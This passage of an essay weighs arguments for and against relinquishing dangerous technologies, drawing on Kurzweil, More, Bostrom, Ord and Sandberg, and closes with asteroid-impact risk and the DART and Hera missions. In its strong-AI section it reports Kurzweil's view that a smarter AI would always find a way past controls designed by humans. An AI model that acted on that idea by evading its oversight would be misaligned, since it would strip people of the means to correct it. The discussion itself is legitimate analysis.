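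That seems a clear improvement, but a rule for weighing both sides doesn't determine in advance which side will be heavier. Someone could follow More's principle carefully and still decide to ban a technology that had a serious chance of killing everyone. The delays Kurzweil objects to cause many deaths, and he thinks a year's delay in heart disease treatments causes a million in the United States alone. Those deaths are a reason to hurry, but the delays are not existential risks.

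Kurzweil still accepts some precaution. He agrees that nobody can rely on trial and error with existential risks. He thinks a particle accelerator is very unlikely to start a runaway reaction, but says the precautionary principle should lead us to take the possibility seriously and analyse it before trying new kinds of experiment.

In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, his reply to Joy, More calls relinquishment both unworkable and unethical. He compares Joy to the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that belief in God is a good bet because it requires little sacrifice and might win eternal happiness. Relinquishment likewise looks like a good bet if it requires little sacrifice and might prevent extinction. More says Joy has set up the bet unfairly. He thinks the sacrifice would be enormous, since billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the new technologies might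 cure. He also puts the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, because governments failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. If only some countries gave up the technologies, he thinks, they would disarm themselves and leave powerful weapons to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition".

If More is right about those facts, relinquishment is a bad bet. But he also says he might reject it even if it improved our chances of survival, because he finds mere survival inadequate and values the unfettered search for knowledge. McKibben would refuse the technologies even if they were safe. Proof of exactly how dangerous they are would therefore not necessarily change either man's mind.

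More also calls ageing and death a "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time. This makes the harm of delay sound like the extinction Joy was trying to prevent, but extinction differs from individual deaths because it would leave no children to survive the dead.

Kurzweil and More disagree sharply about how dangerous genetic engineering is. More left it out of his reply because he considered it an insignificant danger next to nanotechnology and AI. Kurzweil thinks it is the most immediate danger of the three, and he has some evidence. In 2001, a year after More wrote, an experiment in Australia accidentally produced a mousepox virus that the mousepox vaccine could not stop.

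### Computer viruses as a test case

Kurzweil's argument depends on defences keeping up with attacks, and his main evidence that they can is the history of computer viruses. Like the things Joy fears, viruses copy themselves and spread. When they first appeared, people worried that they would eventually destroy the networks they infected. Programmers responded to each new virus, and in 2000 Kurzweil estimated the damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people got from their computers and networks. He credits openness for this, because responsible programmers knew how viruses worked. He thinks they would have responded much more slowly if that knowledge had been restricted.

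The obvious objection is that computer viruses don't kill people. Kurzweil granted this in 2000, but by 2005 he had partly changed his mind, because software was landing aircraft and monitoring patients in intensive care. He thinks the difference supports his argument anyway. People release computer viruses freely because they expect them to be only a nuisance, and the rest of us don't try very hard to stop them. If a virus could kill on a large scale, fewer people would release it and society would respond far more seriously.

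Kurzweil is probably right on both counts, but neither point is enough. If defenders stopped 999 of every 1,000 computer virus attacks, that would be an excellent record, since the one that got through would do limited damage and people could repair their machines. The same record against replicators that could destroy the biosphere would mean extinction. He measures success by comparing total damage with total benefit, which is sensible only if we can recover from any single failure.

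A deeper problem is that the defences developed by trial and error, which Kurzweil says we can't rely on for existential risks. He says that nobody planned them as a grand project, and that they grew through small responses to each new challenge. A more serious response is also little use if it begins after the first attack.

The SARS outbreak of 2003 is a better test, because it involved a biological virus that killed an estimated 14 to 20 per cent of the people it infected. Kurzweil says researchers sequenced its genome within 31 days of the outbreak, which allowed them to develop a test that identified carriers quickly. Health authorities also used quarantine and face masks, neither of which was new. The response is evidence that technological progress can speed up a defence. But nobody had designed SARS to evade defences, and Kurzweil himself says an attacker could engineer a virus that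 spreads more easily, stays hidden for longer and kills almost everyone it infects.

He also notices that the two fields work under different rules. Programmers can release a defence as soon as they write it. Drug developers wait five to ten years for the US Food and Drug Administration to approve a new drug, while bioterrorists don't need approval. So he wants regulators to move faster and governments to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defences, especially antiviral drugs. He also wants random blood tests around the world to catch new pathogens early. These seem like good ideas whether or not the comparison with computer viruses works, and someone who wanted to ban the most dangerous research could support all of them.

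For nanotechnology, Kurzweil wants an "immune system" of defensive nanobots spread throughout the environment. Joy objected that it might attack the world it was supposed to protect. Kurzweil replies that nobody would give up their own immune system for fear of autoimmune disease. But we need an immune system because germs already exist. Joy wants to prevent rogue nanobots, which do not exist yet, from ever being created. In an imaginary conversation at the end of the chapter, Charles Darwin points out that a hacker could turn the defensive nanobots, already deployed worldwide, into the stealth attack described earlier, and Kurzweil's character answers, "we'll have to be careful about that, won't we?"

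### What Kurzweil would restrain

Kurzweil does want some restraint. He supports the Foresight Institute's guideline on self-replication, though he would exempt defensive nanobots and self-replicating probes for exploring other planetary systems. The institute's other guidelines call for making replicating systems traceable, discouraging designs that let them evolve, and sharing molecular manufacturing technology only with people who accept the rules.

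Kurzweil thinks such rules would probably prevent accidents, but that each would hold off a deliberate attacker only up to a certain level of skill. The secure-server design, which Merkle calls the "broadcast architecture", works only if a machine doesn't pass its replication codes to its copies. An attacker could modify the machine to keep the codes. A designer could give it too little memory to hold them all, but the attacker could then add memory. Encryption would help for a while, but Kurzweil points out how easily people have broken the protection on music files.

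Kurzweil would also restrict access to some knowledge. In the book, he agrees with Joy that the gene sequences of pathogens should not be published on the internet, and in 2005 the two men wrote a newspaper article against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. This would limit access to knowledge and not the pursuit of it, but it is still hard to reconcile with his view that people controlled computer viruses because knowledge about them was widely available. Perhaps the difference is that a programmer who reads about a new computer virus can write a defence quickly, while developing a vaccine from the genome of a deadly flu takes much longer. If so, openness is safe only where defence is fast, and the case for secrecy becomes stronger as defence becomes slower.

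Kurzweil accepts some moratoriums. When scientists began splicing genes in the 1970s, the biologists Maxine Singer and Paul Berg suggested a moratorium until people could deal with the safety concerns. It lasted ten months and ended with guidelines agreed at a conference in Asilomar, California. Kurzweil thinks the guidelines worked well and that similar "well-defined and targeted" moratoriums may sometimes be necessary, although he doubts that nanotechnology will need one. Surgeons also adopted a moratorium on transplanting certain animal organs into humans, for fear of spreading dormant viruses. Kurzweil is less happy with that one because it may delay organs for millions of dying patients.

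### Strong AI

None of this works for strong AI. In 2005 Kurzweil expected each dangerous technology to protect us from the one before. Defensive nanobots would end the danger from engineered viruses in the 2020s, and strong AI would then keep our defences ahead of malicious nanobots. But he also thought that each was more dangerous than the last, and nothing comes after strong AI to protect us from it. Another character adds "Assuming it's on our side" when Kurzweil's character says that strong AI will defend us.

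The broadcast architecture would fail for AI because it works only if the machines aren't intelligent enough to get around it. Kurzweil writes that "intelligence is inherently impossible to control" and that a greater intelligence will always find a way past measures designed by a lesser one. He cites Yudkowsky's warning that the initial design of a self-improving AI must contain no errors from which we couldn't recover. Yudkowsky later concluded that governments should stop people from building such an AI. Kurzweil's strategy, which he admits is vague, was to promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in human society, in the hope that AI would absorb them.

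Kurzweil opposes broad bans chiefly because they would prevent people from developing defences, but he has no technical defence to offer against strong AI. This leaves a large gap in his case against relinquishment. He could still argue that a ban would drive the work underground or require a tyranny, but not that it would deprive us of a known means of protection against AI itself.

Kurzweil argued along the same lines in a later interview with Fortune (2017). He called biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI "potentially existential risks", but said that technology has historically helped us more than it has hurt us. That is a fair judgement of the past, though it is weak evidence about extinction, because only a species that has survived can look back at its history.

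Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, wrote that it is very difficult to usefully restrict any fundamental AI capability, partly because general intelligence is such a broad idea. He also thought we won't fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explains them, just as the best human Go player could not fully understand the strategy of a far stronger program. He expected military powers to race for superintelligence, which would make them more likely to neglect safety. Joy or Yudkowsky could have used any of these points to argue for stopping.

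Kurzweil still describes himself as cautiously optimistic. He welcomed research into getting AI systems to reveal all the relevant information they have, as well as early regulation such as the European Union's AI Act, though he expected it to contain mistakes. He put more hope in the market, because customers have to accept each step toward superintelligence, which gives developers strong incentives to make AI beneficial. He also thinks AI will reflect our values because people are merging with their machines, so AI "will *be* us". The market incentives are real, but customers can reject only the faults they notice, and they may miss an important one if nobody can understand most of a superintelligence's decisions.

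Kurzweil also saw the absence of nuclear war as a sign that we can handle AI responsibly. When he was growing up, most people around him thought such a war was almost inevitable. But people decided whether to launch nuclear missiles, whereas some of the restraint on a superintelligence would have to come from the AI itself.

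## The view that delay is cheap but permanent restraint is a catastrophe

Nick Bostrom would let governments use force, as a last resort, to stop a dangerous technology from spreading before anyone had a defence against it. He also thinks that if humanity stopped developing technology for good, the result would belong in the same category as extinction. These views are consistent because a delay is temporary. Toby Ord takes much the same position. Both agree with Joy that slowing down can be wise, and with Kurzweil that stopping for good would be a disaster.

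### Bostrom's classification

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom divides existential risks into four groups. In a "bang", a fairly sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life. In a "crunch", people survive but permanently lose the chance to become posthuman, by which he means much more capable and longer-lived than we are. In a "shriek", they become posthuman but achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses almost everything we value.

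A permanent, worldwide ban on new technology would be a crunch. A crunch can have several causes, such as a collapse after which people can't rebuild because earlier generations have used up the coal and oil that were easy to extract. The cause closest to relinquishment is a "misguided world government or another static social equilibrium". Bostrom imagines a religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and can't be overthrown. He compares this with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which most people are comfortable and content, so a crunch need not involve much suffering.

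A society could stop developing without a world government, and without anyone having decided that it should. Many regions have trouble building institutions that support growth, and in many places progress has stood still or gone backwards for long periods. Bostrom separately lists the possibility that people keep trying to reach the posthuman stage and find it too difficult. He doesn't think we could be said to cause that outcome. Relinquishment would leave humanity in the same condition, but by choice.

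Bostrom thought permanent restraint would be terrible, but he considered a crunch much less probable than a bang. He advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking unless development slowed substantially. This is easy to miss when someone cites him against a ban. A supporter of a pause can accept his whole classification and still think the pause is less likely to last forever than the technology is to kill everyone.

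In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom replaced the crunch category with "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.

He describes three forms of permanent stagnation. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity permanently loses much of its present technology and wealth. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gave the example of a catastrophe that brings down civilisation and also ruins the environment. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers in an endless cycle.

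A successful permanent ban would produce a plateau, which Bostrom would call an existential catastrophe even if no disaster ever came. The ban could also make a collapse more likely if it deprived people of something they needed to survive a disaster.

### Ord on renouncing technology

Ord blames our present danger on a gap between power and wisdom. Technology has made us strong enough to destroy ourselves, while our maturity, coordination and foresight have improved only haltingly. Joy's diagnosis is similar, and one obvious response is to hold power back until wisdom catches up. Ord is in no hurry for more power and rejects a "grand strategy of haste". Whole galaxies recede beyond our reach every year, but he puts the relative loss at only about one part in five billion a year.

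Permanent restraint is different from delay. Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, and in *The Precipice* he allows that people might want to live in one. One of his examples is a world that completely renounces further technological progress, because, he explains in a brief aside, natural risks would then be certain to destroy us.

Ord's remark is much closer to the asteroid slogan than anything in Kurzweil's chapter. It is also narrower than the slogan, since it concerns permanently giving up all further progress. It doesn't count against a ban that covers only some technologies or lasts only for decades.

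### The argument without the asteroid

Suppose astronomers and geologists proved that nothing natural would threaten humanity for as long as the Earth stays habitable. Ord's stated reason for calling the renunciation of technology a catastrophe would no longer apply, but Bostrom's would. Even if people at a technological plateau lived safely and happily for hundreds of millions of years, he would count the difference between their history and the one they could have had as a loss. This loss is an existential catastrophe only if humanity's potential is vast, losing it matters morally, and the halt in technology is permanent.

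Ord writes that if our descendants learn to live beyond the Earth, they could have trillions of years to explore billions of worlds. A humanity that stayed on Earth could still last a thousand or more times as long as its history so far, but it would lose everything after that.

*Summary: High risk, low reward* describes a model that casts doubt on these figures. In the model, a future century has value only if humanity survives to see it. If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, humanity can expect to survive (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries. That is four centuries at a risk of 20 per cent and 99 at a risk of 1 per cent. Removing all the risk from the present century would raise these numbers to five and 100. If every century is worth the same, the gain in either case is one century's worth of value.

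The model was built to question the value of preventing extinction, but it also affects the case against stagnation. If continued progress carried a 20 per cent risk per century and a permanent ban cut this to 1 per cent, humanity could expect four centuries with progress or 99 under the ban. Each century of progress would then have to be about 25 times as valuable as a century under the ban for progress to be worth choosing. These numbers are only illustrative, and a ban might raise the risk instead. But on this model, the vast future Ord describes is worth very little in expectation unless people can eventually make the risk per century tiny and keep it there. Ord thinks they can, and that the present is an unusually dangerous time which humanity can get through.

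Permanent restraint would also be hard to achieve. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), points out that when a country stopped its own growth in the past, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A stop could last only if there were no outsiders, as in what he calls a "singleton", a world order with a single independent agent at the top. He finds it implausible that the human condition will stay as it is, since that would break several old trends. If the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half-century, it would be almost fifty times larger in 2100. Such a trend suggests that a plateau would last only if something powerful maintained it, though it doesn't prove that growth must continue.

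### People who will never exist

Some people don't think that a life that never happens is a loss. They hold that a choice is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that someone who never exists can't be worse off. A civilisation that stayed on a plateau might have far fewer people than one spread across many planets, but on this view never existing wouldn't be bad for the missing people.

One reply is that people on the plateau would be worse off because they would die of diseases that further research could have cured, but this runs into what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A worldwide ban would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations the population would be completely different people. None of them could say that the ban had made their own life worse, since they would not have been born without it. A better reply is that the non-identity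 reasoning would also excuse a generation that poisoned the soil for everyone born two centuries later, which very few people would accept.

Those who care only about people already alive also have to reconsider whether delay does little harm. Bostrom notes in the 2002 paper that many people now living want the chance to become posthuman. If we defined a desirable future with special reference to them, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would have died first. He allows for exceptions if life extension improves quickly or enough people have their bodies frozen. He doesn't say whether we should define a desirable future this way.

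Someone with fifty years left to live would lose as much from an eighty-year pause as from a permanent ban. The view that delay does little harm but permanent restraint is a catastrophe therefore makes sense only if future people count for a great deal. If they don't, the two differ little, and we have to judge either both terrible or neither.

### A modest civilisation that lasts

McKibben thinks people already have enough. *Why can't we accept the human condition as it existed in…*, by H.F., describes what a world built on this idea might be like. In that world, humans remain the dominant intelligent species on land for roughly ten thousand years or more. AI never has much social or economic impact, either because nobody develops it far or because governments limit it, and nobody uploads a mind to a computer. It is hard to see this as a catastrophe comparable to everyone dying.

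Ten thousand years of modest civilisation might not, strictly speaking, be an existential catastrophe even for Bostrom. That is twice as long as recorded history, but short compared with the hundreds of millions of years for which the Earth will stay habitable. If people took up advanced technology again afterwards, the period would only have been a very long delay. Bostrom and H.F. disagree only if the modest civilisation never chooses to become anything else, or is never able to.

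Such a civilisation also might not remain pleasant. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always outgrow food and push the poor back to subsistence. He has been wrong so far because economies have grown faster than populations, partly because people in rich countries started having fewer children. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom predicts that Malthus would eventually be right if society were frozen in its present state, because groups that want large families would gradually make up more of the population. His example is the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control. Hutterite women have nine children on average, and the community has kept growing even though many members leave.

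People in a frozen society could avoid this by limiting births, and they might do so willingly. But if some groups refused, somebody would have to force them, and a society meant to preserve ordinary human life would then be policing whether people have children. Bostrom's prediction is far from certain, since the children of large families may not want large families themselves. It does show that keeping the human condition as it is would take continual effort, not just an end to invention.

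In January 2024, H.F. added a note saying that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic and that even a long pause in AI development might not be feasible. H.F. had changed views on what people can do, but not on what would be good. Someone can accept every practical objection to a modest civilisation and still think it would be good enough if we could have it, and so not a loss of potential.

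### The charge of a built-in ideal

*Democratising Risk* questions the idea of potential. People who value virtue, freedom or equality may see nothing abhorrent in a long future without industry, so whether that counts as a catastrophe depends on whose idea of potential one uses. David Atkinson made a religious version of this complaint when he reviewed Ord's book for the Church Times, calling its vision of the future materialistic.

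This is a fair criticism of the 2002 classification. Bostrom defined a crunch as a failure to become posthuman, and someone who doesn't want to become posthuman has no reason to mind that. Bostrom can't answer that technology is obviously part of our potential, since that is what the critics dispute.

The 2013 version is easier to defend, because technological maturity concerns what people can do, not what they become. A mature civilisation could cure every disease and then decide to live in villages. Bostrom also argues that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so we should want to preserve our ability to work it out and act on the answer. A delay leaves that ability intact and may even improve it, whereas a permanent stop takes the decision away from everyone who comes later, including people who might have understood it better than we do.

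This is the strongest reason for treating permanent restraint differently from delay, and it doesn't depend on admiring machines. But it assumes that having more options is good, which McKibben denies. If he is right that engineering children would destroy meaningful choice, a later generation can't have both the technology and meaningful choice, and refusing the technology may be the only way to protect that choice.

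### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom doubts that people could permanently give up only the most dangerous designs while continuing with most technology, which is an obvious compromise if stopping all technology for good would be a catastrophe. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg discusses what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. For example, Leonardo da Vinci imagined a flying machine with a rotating screw, and people built helicopters a few centuries later.

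The conjecture means that if a capability matters, such as flying or editing genes, people will find some way to get it. It doesn't mean that they will build every possible machine. Sandberg points out that the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever make.

If the conjecture is true, its "unless" clause leaves humanity only two possible long-run futures. Either development stops, which is permanent stagnation, or people eventually acquire every dangerous capability that is physically possible. Fine-grained relinquishment could delay a particular weapon but not prevent it permanently.

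The unilateralist's curse, as Sandberg and others call it, is one reason to believe the conjecture. Suppose twenty laboratories could each release a technology that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is about 64 per cent, even though all twenty mean well. That chance approaches certainty as the number of laboratories grows.

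The historical evidence is less clear. Sandberg thinks bans on human reproductive cloning have worked because hardly anyone wants it. No army has a useful way of controlling the weather, decades after a 1977 treaty forbade it. Neither case refutes the conjecture, because it sets no deadline. But the lack of a deadline also makes it hard to imagine what would refute it. And a government that could prevent a weapon from being built for three hundred years might not care much that somebody would eventually build it.

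### Differential technological development

Even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, they can influence which ones come first. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies. In biotechnology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay the development of biological weapons as much as possible.

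Sandberg uses alternative histories to show how the same inventions can bring very different risks depending on the order in which they arrive. Nothing obvious prevented people from discovering vaccines before they began long sea voyages, and if they had, they might have prevented the epidemics that devastated the New World. If they had developed space rockets before nuclear weapons, they might have had settlements beyond the Earth by the time a nuclear war was possible.

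Bostrom tries to avoid the choice between relinquishing technology and racing ahead with it by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Relinquishing and racing ahead both treat technology as one thing that can only speed up or slow down. If a weapon is ten years away and a defence against it is fifteen, a general slowdown that doubles both times widens the gap from five years to ten, and a general speed-up still leaves the weapon first. Delaying the weapon by six years, or bringing the defence forward by six, would put the defence first without giving up anything permanently.

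Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Whether advancing progress in general is good depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity, and we know very little about that. He suggests either learning more about this connection or concentrating on advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

Speeding up protective technology has a practical advantage over banning dangerous technology, because a defence may need only one organisation willing to pay for it, while a single laboratory that disagrees can make a ban fail. Sandberg's clearest example is encryption. Quantum computers, once fully developed, will be able to break nearly all the codes now in use, but companies and governments are racing to introduce codes that can withstand them, and nobody has had to ban quantum computing. Solar power suggests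 that deliberate support can speed up a technology a great deal, since the price of panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of total shipments.

These are favourable cases, because a code that resists quantum computers is no use as a weapon and a single break-in won't end the world. Bostrom admits that one breach could be terminal with self-replicating nanobots. The delay then has to hold everywhere until the defence is ready, so his approach still needs a temporary ban.

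It also requires people to know which technologies are dangerous. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that did not reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of it in designing the stealth bomber. Even people who agree on the facts may disagree about whether to delay a technology. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers and because we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares would put it at the top of the list of things to delay.

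### Why surveillance is hard to sort

More knowledge might have helped Ufimtsev's censors make the right decision, but it doesn't help with surveillance. Bostrom says we have a strong initial reason to pursue surveillance technology as vigorously as possible, since it would make necessary regulations easier to enforce. If a terrorist were building a replicator in a garage, better surveillance might be the only way to find out in time. But earlier in the same paper, he says advanced surveillance could protect a misguided world government from revolt and so allow it to hold humanity back forever.

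The protective and dangerous uses of surveillance both depend on finding out what people want to hide, so nobody can speed up one and slow down the other. If surveillance stays weak, people will evade bans on the worst weapons, but surveillance strong enough to make those bans reliable may also be strong enough to make a ban on everything permanent.

Bostrom is aware of the problem, and in a footnote he endorses the writer David Brin's idea of two-way transparency, in which the public can watch the agencies that watch them. This might well make surveillance safer by changing who controls it, but the order in which people invent things would make no difference.

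## How large the asteroid danger is, and what defending against it requires

Asteroid defence should be easier to classify than surveillance. A telescope that finds asteroids can't be used to oppress anyone, and a spacecraft that pushes one off course seems useful only for protection. Kurzweil treated it this way in 2005, when he forecast in a single paragraph that technology would soon deal with the problem. Whether restraint would leave us exposed depends on how often asteroids arrive, what it takes to stop one, and whether stopping one involves any of the technologies that people want to give up.

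### How often large asteroids hit the Earth

No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, so astronomers estimate the danger from the objects they can see in orbits close to the Earth's. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, started with more than 15,000 near-Earth objects that the Catalina Sky Survey had detected since 2013, and estimated how many the survey had missed. They used infrared measurements to convert brightness into size, because a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. They estimate that there are about 830 near-Earth objects more than 1 kilometre across and about 20,000 more than 140 metres across.

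| Diameter | Average time between impacts | What an impact would do | Share already found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 140 m | About 20,000 years | Devastate a region, or do little harm in a remote ocean | About 45% |
| Over 1 km | About 600,000 years | Affect the whole world | About 95% |
| Over 10 km | About 150 million years | Probably cause a mass extinction | Almost certainly all |

The intervals for the two smaller sizes come from Nesvorný and colleagues, and the figures for the largest come from Ord's *The Precipice*. The other shares are calculated from NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025). It lists 874 known asteroids over 1 kilometre, with about 50 more still to find, and 11,373 known asteroids over 140 metres, with about 14,000 more still to find.

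These numbers look more precise than they are. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of five million near-Earth objects over 150 years, in which three hit the Earth. Scaled to the real population, this implies that an object over 140 metres hits the Earth about once in 11,000 years, nearly twice as often as in the table. One more or one fewer simulated hit would have changed that rate by a third. Estimates published since 1941 range from one impact in 2,000 years to one in 100,000, though most recent ones fall near the middle.

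The smallest class of asteroid in the table has by far the most undiscovered members, but an impact by one would devastate a region rather than threaten humanity's survival. In June 2020, asteroid 2020 LD, between 50 and 200 metres across, came within the Moon's orbit, and astronomers discovered it only after it had passed. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) estimates that an impact would have released the energy of 200 megatons of TNT, dug a crater 3.5 kilometres wide and levelled buildings more than 20 kilometres away.

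The danger to the human species comes from objects large enough to change the climate. They could throw up so much dust that plants stopped photosynthesising, and start fires on several continents as hot debris fell back to the ground. Nobody knows exactly how large an asteroid would have to be to do this, and Nugent and colleagues point out that scientists have very little data on such effects.

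### How a search lowers the risk

The chance that an asteroid more than 1 kilometre across will hit the Earth in an average century is about 1 in 6,000. Astronomers have found about 95 per cent of these asteroids and calculated where they are going, and ESA's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025) reports that no known asteroid of any size is a cause for concern for the foreseeable future. Nearly all the remaining danger comes from the 50 or so large asteroids that nobody has found, and the chance that one of them will hit us in the next hundred years is roughly 1 in 115,000.

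As with the first atomic test, the estimated risk depends on what people know, and it has fallen by a factor of about twenty because astronomers have learned more about the asteroids' orbits. The old figure of 1 in 6,000 was an average over all the orbits the asteroids might have had, and most of that uncertainty has gone. If astronomers had instead found a large asteroid on course for the Earth, the estimate would have jumped, but we would also have had some warning.

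The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how the estimated probability of an impact can rise before falling almost to zero. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024, and by the following February they gave it about a 3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was around 60 metres across, large enough to wreck a city. The early observations allowed for a wide band of possible paths, and the Earth lay inside it. New observations narrowed the band, though the asteroid's actual path stayed the same. At first the Earth took up a larger share of the narrower band, so the probability rose. Once the band had narrowed past the Earth, the probability fell almost to zero. The asteroid still had about a 4 per cent chance of hitting the Moon until observations with the James Webb Space Telescope ruled that out too, as ESA's *Newsletter April 2026* (2026) records.

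Astronomers have to keep searching for asteroids. They can calculate most orbits reliably for about a century, after which small errors add up, and new objects occasionally drift in from the asteroid belt. A society that stopped using telescopes would gradually return to the old risk of 1 in 6,000.

Long-period comets are harder to find in time. They spend nearly all their lives far beyond the planets, and Nugent and colleagues say astronomers know less about their numbers than about those of near-Earth asteroids. They can also arrive three times as fast as an average asteroid, so a comet of the same mass could hit with nine times the energy. Telescopes on the ground also can't see bodies that approach from the direction of the Sun, because of its glare.

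### How small natural risk is overall

Ord estimates that an asteroid or comet has about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He puts the chance at about 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcanic eruption, and about the same for all natural causes together. These are his own judgements, and he warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. He puts the man-made risk at about 1 in 6.

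His figure for asteroids is lower than the chance of an impact because most impacts by objects a few kilometres across would leave survivors. He estimates that asteroids make up only about a hundredth of natural risk and that volcanoes make up nearly all the rest. A supervolcano would therefore be a stronger example than an asteroid for an argument against relinquishment based on natural dangers.

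We can also check the total without knowing anything about asteroids or volcanoes. If the yearly chance of natural extinction has always been *μ*, the chance of surviving for *T* years is (1 − *μ*)<sup>*T*</sup>, which is very close to *e*<sup>−*μT*</sup>. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) apply this kind of reasoning to the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has existed.

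If the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, our species would have had less than a one in a million chance of surviving this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the true risk is probably below that too. The genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct relatives, has survived about ten times as long, so the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three limits come to about 1 in 140, 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century is just below the lowest of them.

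The obvious objection is survivorship bias. However high the true risk was, anyone who asks about it will find that their ancestors survived, so perhaps we can't infer anything about the risk from our survival.

One reply is that our long record is still evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, most intelligent species would last only a thousand years or so, and a typical observer would look back on a much shorter history than ours. But this reply assumes that people could have asked about the risk early in their species' history. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop probability theory, everyone who asks will have a long record, however dangerous the world is.

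Evidence that doesn't depend on our having survived is safer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that their limits agree with the extinction rates of other mammals, the usual lifespans of species related to ours and the frequency of mass extinctions. We could have observed a high extinction rate among other mammals, but we don't. The evidence for asteroids is even better, because Nesvorný and colleagues count objects in orbit now, and that number doesn't depend on whether an asteroid killed our ancestors. Their results also roughly agree with the number of craters on the Moon, which doesn't depend on our survival either.

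A more serious limitation is that the calculation covers only extinction. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments in which people live. For most of those 200,000 years people were foragers, with no industry or large-scale farming to lose. An eruption that foragers survived might still bring down a civilisation that depends on harvests and trade, and if the survivors could never rebuild it, that would also be an existential catastrophe. We can't estimate how likely this is from our survival as foragers, and civilisation has existed for only a few thousand years, far too short a time to rule out a danger that arises once in 50,000 years.

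### Kurzweil's forecast and the DART mission

NASA made the first real test of asteroid deflection within the two decades Kurzweil had allowed. On 26 September 2022 it crashed DART, a spacecraft weighing about half a tonne, into the asteroid Dimorphos at 6.1 kilometres per second.

Dimorphos, which is 151 metres across, was a convenient target because it orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, and astronomers could measure the effect of the impact from Earth by timing that orbit. The orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes before the impact and about 33 minutes less afterwards. ESA's *DART impact might have reshaped Hera's target asteroid* (2024) gives the uncertainty as one minute either way. The change was much greater than simulations had predicted.

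The main reason was recoil. The crash threw out a plume of debris more than 10,000 kilometres long, and material flying backwards pushed the asteroid forwards, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. Engineers divide the total push by the push from the spacecraft alone and call the result beta. If an asteroid simply absorbed the spacecraft, beta would be 1. Calculating beta for Dimorphos requires the asteroid's mass, which nobody had measured when DART struck.

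The European Space Agency sent a second spacecraft, Hera, to find out. It reached the asteroids in November 2026, and the team presented its first results on 25 November. According to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026), DART flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater as wide as the asteroid and left it tumbling chaotically. Hera also found hundreds of boulders, a few metres across, orbiting the pair.

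Almost nobody had expected these results. Hera's mission manager told the news agency EFE that the team had imagined a crater 10 metres wide when the project began, according to Cooperativa's *La misión Hera presentó hallazgos sorprendentes del experimento DART de defensa planetaria* (2026). In 2024 a group at the University of Bern ran about 250 simulations and concluded that Hera would probably find no crater, because the impact had remodelled the whole asteroid. The technique worked, but engineers could not predict its effect. The surprise was a pleasant one on a harmless asteroid, but a dangerous asteroid might break up or barely move.

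Hera should make the outcome of the next deflection attempt easier to predict. ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026) reports that Hera was due to move to about 13 kilometres from the asteroids in December and to release two small satellites in January 2027. One of them will use radar to look inside Dimorphos. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) explains that measuring Dimorphos's mass will let researchers calculate how much momentum the crash transferred and judge how other asteroids might respond.

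Kurzweil was right that people would soon be able to move an asteroid, but he also wrote that our civilisation would "readily" destroy one. DART showed that deflection can work, but it didn't destroy Dimorphos, and no spacecraft is ready to repeat the experiment on a threatening object. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that humanity had no way to deflect the tens of thousands of asteroids that could demolish a city.

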